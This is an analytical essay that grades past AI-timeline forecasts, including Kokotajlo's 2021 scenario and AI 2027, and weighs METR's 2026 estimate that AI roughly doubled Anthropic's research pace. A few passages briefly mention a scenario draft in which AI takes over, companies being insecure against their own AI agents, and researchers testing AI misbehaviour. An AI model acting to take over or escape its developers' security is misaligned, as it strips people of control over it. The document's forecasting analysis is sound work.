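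Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken because they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the options. An AI researcher who gave an argument instead of relying on intuition could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three other people were in both groups.

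Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes Armstrong's new figures, which sort people by what they do:

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
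| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. People who choose to work on AGI probably already expected it fairly soon. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* estimates that picking forecasters from such optimistic groups makes the median date about two decades earlier, and that using public statements instead of surveys makes it less than a decade earlier.

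The correction left the "20 years away" pattern mostly intact. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. If people always give the same answer, we can't learn from it when AI will arrive, but this doesn't show that the dates are wrong. Someone who in 2010 gave the usual answer of 16 to 25 years was predicting AI between 2026 and 2035. The 15 failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012.

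In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' estimate of the time until machines can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

Muehlhauser had also come across the argument that we should discount today's AI forecasts because people have repeatedly over-hyped AI. The oldest predictions in the collection give this some support, since all six expected AI sooner than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (AI Impacts, 2015). However, in a 1970s survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie, 63 respondents gave a median of 50 years, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. That median is rough because Michie apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years. Still, the early optimists who made public predictions may not have been typical of their field.

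### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast on hardware. In a 1998 essay he compared the retina with computer programs that do similar work, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He extended the trend in computer prices and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

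A high-end graphics card now does roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per second, so Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. But a fast enough computer doesn't become intelligent by itself. Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind, while later forecasts based on biological anchors also included the far larger amount needed to train one.

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, treated biological evolution, technology and computing as parts of one accelerating process. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, was a key input. Armstrong and Sotala quote his prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge holds text conversations with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing expected machines to fool judges 30% of the time by 2000.

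Kurzweil's prediction has three years left, but whether it comes true will depend on the test's rules. A machine can pass a five-minute chat with a member of the public long before it can pass hours of questioning by experts. Even a clear pass would not show that AI can do most jobs.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also relied on the growth of computing power. On his blog in 2011, he gave a distribution for human-level AGI with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming no disaster such as a nuclear war. 2025 passed without general agreement that AGI had arrived, but this is only weak evidence against his forecast because he put most of the probability on later years.

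Legg's date was much earlier than most of his contemporaries'. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061 as the date for machines that can do every task, and the AI Futures Project puts Kokotajlo's 2018 median at roughly 2070. In an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Kokotajlo has since named Legg among the people who were "most right". That judgment depends on AGI coming soon. If the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is right about 2050, Legg's date was more than twenty years too early.

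Even if AGI arrives in 2028, we should be careful about how much credit to give Legg. Suppose 60 people scatter their predictions evenly over a century. About six will name the right decade, whichever it is, and we will remember those six. Legg's reasoning still deserves some credit, because computing power did turn out to matter a great deal. But to judge how much, we would need to know how many people used similar reasoning and got a different date.

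### "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He described each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, a method he used again for AI 2027. He expected reality to diverge from his scenario quickly.

Several people have since graded it. Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers the years up to 2024, and Astral Codex Ten lists a few of the main errors. The table combines their findings.

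| Year in the story | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn text predictors into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out that November | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue is high enough to recover training costs within about a year | OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $2 billion | Right |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger AI system | Some companies trained bigger ones | Disputed |
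| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US restricted exports in late 2022 | Right, but about two years late |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Growth continued | Wrong |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda grows and splits the internet into rival territories | Little of this is visible | Mostly wrong |
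| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Cicero did so in 2022 | Right, but three years late |
| 2025 | Companies improve AI by letting it run longer before it answers | Reasoning systems work this way | Right |
| 2025 | Researchers tempt AI systems to misbehave and get confusing results | They did, and argued over the results | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | They did | Right |
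| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Billions do, according to Kokotajlo | Too low |
| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users | This has not become a major product | Wrong |

The story's worst error was about propaganda. Kokotajlo expected technology companies to use AI to push political views, and their opponents to build separate online services in response. He now thinks he was probably wrong, but only the platforms and the people who run fake accounts have the data, so part of the prediction may never be graded reliably.

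The score for the claim about export controls depends on the grader. The story says the two countries are in a "full-on chip battle" in 2024, which was true, and doesn't date the first controls. Astral Codex Ten still counts the claim as a miss because the restrictions began in 2022.

The Diplomacy prediction is a more interesting miss because Kokotajlo also got the mechanism wrong. He thought companies would create AI agents by training language systems on games, but they trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead. Useful agents still arrived roughly when he expected. Cicero's result was also weaker than it sounds. Kokotajlo recalls that its opponents didn't know they were playing against an AI, and might have exploited it if they had.

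*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* grades 35 claims about the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of correct claims fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. Technical claims were correct more often than claims about society, and when the story was wrong about AI's abilities, it tended to underestimate them. The grader spent only about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after consulting Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. The grader counted the claim that nobody would train a bigger AI system in 2024 among the most impressive successes, but Collier considered it an error, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

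### Hindsight and luck

Hindsight makes vague claims look more accurate. The story describes "bureaucracies" of AI components that pass work to one another, which anyone who has used today's agents will easily recognise, but a reader in 2021 could have imagined something quite different. Its statement that "the hype is building" is also vague enough to fit almost any year since.

Kokotajlo anticipated the opposite problem, that critics would use hindsight to mock the story's errors. He challenged them to produce an equally detailed scenario they had written in 2021 that turned out more accurate. This is a fair way to compare forecasters, but so few people wrote such scenarios that winning the comparison doesn't prove much.

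Selection is also a problem. Suppose 20 people write scenarios and each has a 10% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one does is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), and people will still be discussing that scenario five years later. Luck alone seems unlikely to explain so many correct technical claims, but selection should make us less impressed.

Kokotajlo may also have been reporting what a small group of insiders already believed. He remembers acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him in 2021 that his story seemed about right. If he was reporting a shared view, the story's success is better evidence for listening to people who follow the technology closely than for any special talent of his.

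The published story also stops just before the part that is hardest to predict, so its good grades are all for earlier years. In a later note, Kokotajlo explained that his median for AGI was about 2029 when he wrote the story, and that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 partly avoids the selection problem, because many people were paying attention to it before they could know how it would turn out. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. They measured a *pace of progress*, where 100% means reality is moving as fast as the scenario. If the scenario reaches some level after six months and reality takes nine, the pace is 6/9, or 67%.

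Their overall figure was about 65%, but the categories differed a lot:

| Category | AI 2027's prediction | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | A rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon | A superhuman coder in March 2027 | METR's measurements | 66% or 104% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
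| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9x by the end of 2026 | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario began | Far behind |
| Computing power | Continued rapid growth | Similar growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The time horizon has two grades because the graph originally published with AI 2027 contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as on that graph and 104% as fast as on a corrected curve from the same forecasting model. The corrected curve is a better test of the forecasters' reasoning, but readers in 2025 saw the original. A forecaster who replaces a prediction after seeing some of the results can easily make it more flattering without meaning to.

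The grade for research speed-up, or uplift, was poor partly because the scenario started from an estimate for early 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo later came to think was too high. Uplift rose during the year, but from a lower starting point, so by the end of 2025 it had only reached the level where the scenario started. Comparing levels therefore makes the rate of improvement look worse than it was. The level still matters, because the scenario's takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up research.

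### How weighting changes the grade

The overall figure depends on how the forecasters combined the results. They averaged by category, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. Taking the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Seven of those 15 predictions were about computing power. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have needed to average only 53% to produce a mean of 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to weight by category because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI systems could do with it. This reason is sensible, and the choice wasn't self-serving, because it made their scenario look less accurate.

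In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate from 65% to 70–90%, again depending on the choice of measures and the averaging method. Some of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the very slow result on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that AI progress had accelerated.

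The forecasters' largest error in August was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They thought AI had clearly become more prominent over the year and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. A different measure may have been better, but forecasters can say that about almost any failed prediction.

### China, security and the race between companies

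Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the scenario's descriptive claims about 2025 were on pace. AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and coding agents changed programmers' work more than personal assistants changed daily life. But some of the claims were easy to get right. They admitted that their description of how companies train AI systems to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

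AI 2027 was wrong about the race between American companies. It puts its fictional leader, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap seemed to be no more than two months. One reader objected that no company was clearly in the lead any more, because each was ahead in different areas. The reader also thought companies were releasing new systems only about a month after they began using them internally, which leaves less time for the secret progress the scenario describes.

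The scenario's biggest descriptive miss was having China "wake up" in mid-2026, when the government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority. The AI Futures Project has not heard of this happening and thinks it probably would have. It thinks the scenario was roughly right that Chinese AI is about six months behind and that China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

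AI 2027 was also too optimistic about security. By this point in the story, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hackers and disloyal employees. The forecasters thought Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level because neither was secure against its own AI agents. They added that the companies might do better if the test covered only the theft of trained AI systems.

### From a pace to a date

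To turn the pace into a new date, the forecasters stretch the time between the scenario's publication and the event:

new date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the scenario's date) / pace

The takeoff in AI 2027 starts in January 2027, which is 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it takes 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, so the takeoff starts in December 2027. It ends around January 2028 in the scenario, after 33 months, and the same calculation moves this to mid-2029. The table gives the results for several of the estimates:

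| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest in February) | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% (February's overall figure) | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% (Kokotajlo's choice in August) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% (highest in August) | March 2027 | May 2028 |

The lowest and highest estimates give starting dates only 13 months apart. This makes the method look more precise than it is, because it assumes the rest of the scenario is correct. If the original scenario puts takeoff five years too early, the pace measured over the first nine months may not reveal the error.

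The calculation also assumes a constant pace. When Lifland and Kokotajlo used the AI Futures Model in February to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, the projected takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Applying a single multiplier also stretches the takeoff, from 12 months to about 18 at a pace of 65%. But the forecasters calculated that pace mostly from benchmarks, money and chips, while the length of the takeoff depends on how well AI can do research. Uplift is their most relevant measure of that, and in August its pace was still much lower than that of the other measures.

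### How much the grades can tell us

Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write AI 2027, chose which claims to grade and estimated some of the outcomes themselves. They published their estimates in a spreadsheet so others can check them, but neither they nor anyone else has direct measurements of something like uplift. In March 2026, a reader asked GPT-5.4 Pro for its own estimate and got 70%, which is close to the forecasters' figure but hardly independent, because the model had read their assessment.

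Outside graders don't always agree. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as open or too early to grade. It calls the claim that open-source AI would fade the clearest miss. Another assessment, *How did Leopold do*, gives that place to the revenue prediction, because the essay predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the top company by revenue had reached $60 billion. AI 2027 predicted too little revenue, with only $55 billion for the leading company in 2026.

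People who answered AI Digest's survey around the end of 2024 underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas AI 2027, from the same period, was close on OpenAI's revenue. Both were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should increase her confidence in AI 2027's more extreme claims. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that AI 2027 covers fewer years than his 2021 story but many more technological changes.

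The events of 2025 and 2026 may only slightly raise the probability of a takeoff like the one in AI 2027. Suppose someone gives such a takeoff a 20% chance. She thinks those two years had a 50% chance of going about as they did if the takeoff is coming, and a 40% chance if it isn't, since a sceptic could also have expected better coding agents and rising revenue. Seeing those years should then raise her probability only to about 24%. Evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research could change it much more, because people who expect a takeoff disagree with sceptics directly about that.

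## Measured speed-up of AI research and the forecasts revised in 2026

Past benchmark trends mostly record how fast people have improved AI. If AI systems do a growing share of that work, extending the old trends gives dates that are too late. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. Forecasters who disagree about whether to expect this feedback may agree about every benchmark score so far, so they can learn more from measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research than from another record score.

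How much AI speeds up AI research depends on what we measure. A researcher may write code 10 times as fast with AI, but her company's AI systems won't improve 10 times as fast, because she still has to wait for computing power to run her experiments. Better algorithms are also only one source of progress. If they account for half of it and the other half doesn't speed up, algorithms have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues therefore stress that speeding up overall progress by 1.7x matters much more than making employees 1.7x as productive.

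### Trials and surveys

The most careful measurement is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, whose abstract is reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Their speed with AI was therefore 0.84x (1/1.19) their speed without it, though they thought it was 1.25x (1/0.8).

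These developers knew their code very well, which left AI less to add, and the AI systems they used are now old. The trial is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's researchers in late 2026. But it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all.

METR considered the follow-up trial's speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x too low because developers had begun to choose their tasks with the experiment in mind. One told METR (2026) that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, because doing them by hand would be so painful. Suppose AI shortens nine of a developer's tasks from 10 hours to 9, and a tenth from 20 hours to 2. Her overall speed-up is 1.33x, but if she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured speed-up is only 1.11x.

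Surveys, by contrast, probably overstate the speed-up. According to METR's *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 in early 2026. METR (2026) warns that surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, though nobody knows how much larger to expect. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, question granularity and framing, and considered the results little evidence about the overall risk.

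Anthropic's employees have since given much higher figures. By October, users of its most capable internal system estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company.

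Records of finished work avoid the problem of self-reports but need interpreting. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that this means coding agents alone must make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as in the earlier period, and notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

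Such a result depends on how important code is to research. In a standard formula from economics, research output is proportional to code^s when other work is held constant, and a larger s means code matters more. Eight times as much code doubles output if s is one third (8^(1/3) = 2), but raises it only about 1.5-fold if s is one fifth. Both increases would be smaller if AI systems wrote longer programs for the same job.

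*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic shortly before Claude Mythos was announced. This estimate is well below the figures from the staff polls and above those from METR's trials.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Another approach is to ignore individual workers and check whether a company's AI systems are improving faster. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

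The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the benchmark scores of unreleased AI systems. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's AI, mostly to analyse data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased AI.

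Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7x with its Haiku 5.5 system, but METR also included newer, unreleased systems.

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and other choices give figures from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including other companies' AI systems reduces the estimate to 1.4x. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its systems are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' systems are.

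The estimated speed-up depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. If Anthropic now gains 19 points a year and used to gain 10, it has sped up 1.9-fold. If it really used to gain 14, the speed-up is only 1.4-fold. METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons its estimate could be too high. It also gives reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further recently.

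Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its AI on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising. Most of the project's staff hold this view, though they still disagree among themselves.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can improve its AI faster for reasons unrelated to automation. Before METR's study, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training computation might explain one strong benchmark result. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

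METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9x, because METR cannot compare Anthropic with a version of the company that developed AI without using it.

The speed-up due to AI is 1 plus AI's share of the extra speed. If the total speed-up is 1.9x and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7x.

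| Total speed-up | If 80% comes from AI | If 50% comes from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.15x |
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.2x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 2x |

Only the lower rows would shock most forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. If the 1.4x figure is right, Greenblatt's forecast was only slightly too low.

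### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so outsiders who saw it might have reached different conclusions.

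Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a serious reason for secrecy if METR is right about the danger, but the secrecy also prevents readers from checking the 80% guess on which the revised forecasts depend.

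The private evidence differed from what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same risk report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic also considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

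In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July systems was low, but finds it plausible that the systems had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, read the study as showing that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

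### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. In April its forecasting model still used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. In August the group added coding uplift and revenue. At that point Kokotajlo, who forecast the earliest dates in the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

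On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected this milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the one in the AI 2027 scenario. The size of that lead depends on the conversion, though, because the scenario already has overall progress going twice as fast by January 2027.

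They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
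| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Besides METR's report, the forecasters had Anthropic's new figures on automation. Almost all of this evidence concerns one company, so the agreement between methods is little help in judging whether other companies have sped up too.

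In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. The forecasters then kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure. Those few simulations tend to start with AI that already has good research taste, so they reach the milestone very quickly. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the forecast dates moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

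Filtering the runs this way treats the 1.7x speed-up as a fact. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 4% chance that the speed-up is that large. She thinks a study like METR's would report such a figure 80% of the time if it is, and 10% of the time if it isn't. After reading the report, she should raise her probability to 25% (0.032 / 0.128). The forecasters had other evidence, and their original 4% may have been too low, but they could also have allowed for the chance that METR's estimate is wrong. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

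Comparing forecasts for different milestones can hide much of the shift or exaggerate it. The group's headline forecasts used to be about an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so forecasts from April may not be comparable. For the same milestone and condition, Kokotajlo's median moved roughly a year earlier, from about the end of 2028 to 2027. Lifland's must have moved further, since in August he expected even the Automated Coder more than two years later than Kokotajlo did.

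The condition is restrictive. In September, while METR was still collecting data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

### The case from real research tasks

Naam makes the most detailed objection to these dates in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which compares benchmark-based forecasts with records of AI performance on actual work at AI companies. In September, OpenAI published monthly success rates for tasks of different lengths, and in November it updated them with a longer series and a revised method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period.

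At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after Naam allowed generously for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. Converting the companies' ECI scores into METR time horizons gives roughly 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times as long, and 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long. The original AI 2027 forecast was more than 100 times too high by this measure.

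A fixed 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 predicted. If horizons on real work double only once a year, five doublings would take five years, and the benchmark trend would be further ahead by then.

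Naam also has a good explanation for the gap, which is that benchmarks favour tidy work that a program can mark. METR's *Notes* cites METR's own finding that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same weakness, because its index is mainly tasks with easily checked answers.

Another reason he doubts the Anthropic result is that part of the company's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training computation, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

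### Replies and views in between

Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code, while a company's researchers already know it. Naam accepts that this could explain a factor of up to 10. If it explains the full factor of 10, only a factor of three or four remains, or about two doublings. But familiarity with the code can't explain why the gap is growing unless the difference between newcomers and experts is growing too.

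A change in what researchers delegate might explain that. Researchers who used to give AI only routine half-hour tasks may start giving it vague ones as it becomes more capable. Its success rate on half-hour tasks could then stay flat while its ability rises. In METR's follow-up trial, the selection of tasks was skewed in the opposite direction, because developers held back the ones that suited AI best. OpenAI could test the explanation by giving its newest AI system the tasks that researchers assigned in June.

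More importantly, AI can speed up research without working reliably on its own. METR was told that Anthropic's research is faster mainly because AI assists people, rather than completing projects independently. Suppose a task takes a researcher an hour, an AI system succeeds at it half the time, and she needs 10 minutes to check its answer. If she does the task herself whenever the AI fails, she spends 40 minutes on average, a speed-up of 1.5x. If checking takes 30 minutes, she saves no time. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is therefore compatible with a large speed-up where checking is quick.

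But this reply supports only part of the November forecast. A company could double its pace with AI that needs constant supervision and still be far from replacing its researchers. The Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without that supervision, and Naam's data are more relevant to that requirement.

Mowshowitz accepts METR's estimate but moved his forecast dates only slightly, because he had already made his major revisions. He argues that someone who looks only at released AI systems can still explain the data as a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but that including the unreleased systems rules this out. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in that conclusion. Lorica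 also considers the central finding significant but doubts how far it applies to more complex work.

### What would favour each side

The AI Futures Model's filtered runs have a median of February 2027, so they can be tested early. If Anthropic's researchers are still directing its projects in mid-2027, those runs were probably too fast, though the group's broader forecast for 2027 could still be right.

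Epoch AI's public index offers a slower test. Its record score has risen by about 14 points a year. If all the leading companies have doubled their pace, the rate should approach 28 points a year once they release their internal systems, adding 7 more points than usual over six months. If the rate stays near 14, that would suggest Anthropic was mainly catching up, unless companies had not released their best systems.

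OpenAI's records of real tasks could be more decisive. Naam's main objection would no longer apply if the 80% horizon in those records started doubling every three or four months on a similar mix of tasks. If the horizon grows slowly while benchmark scores keep climbing, forecasters should stop using those scores to predict when AI can run research alone.

Anthropic could help settle how much of the speed-up comes from AI. McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks of METR's report. If Anthropic discloses which research steps became faster and how much extra staff and computing power went into them, outsiders could replace METR's 80% with their own estimate.
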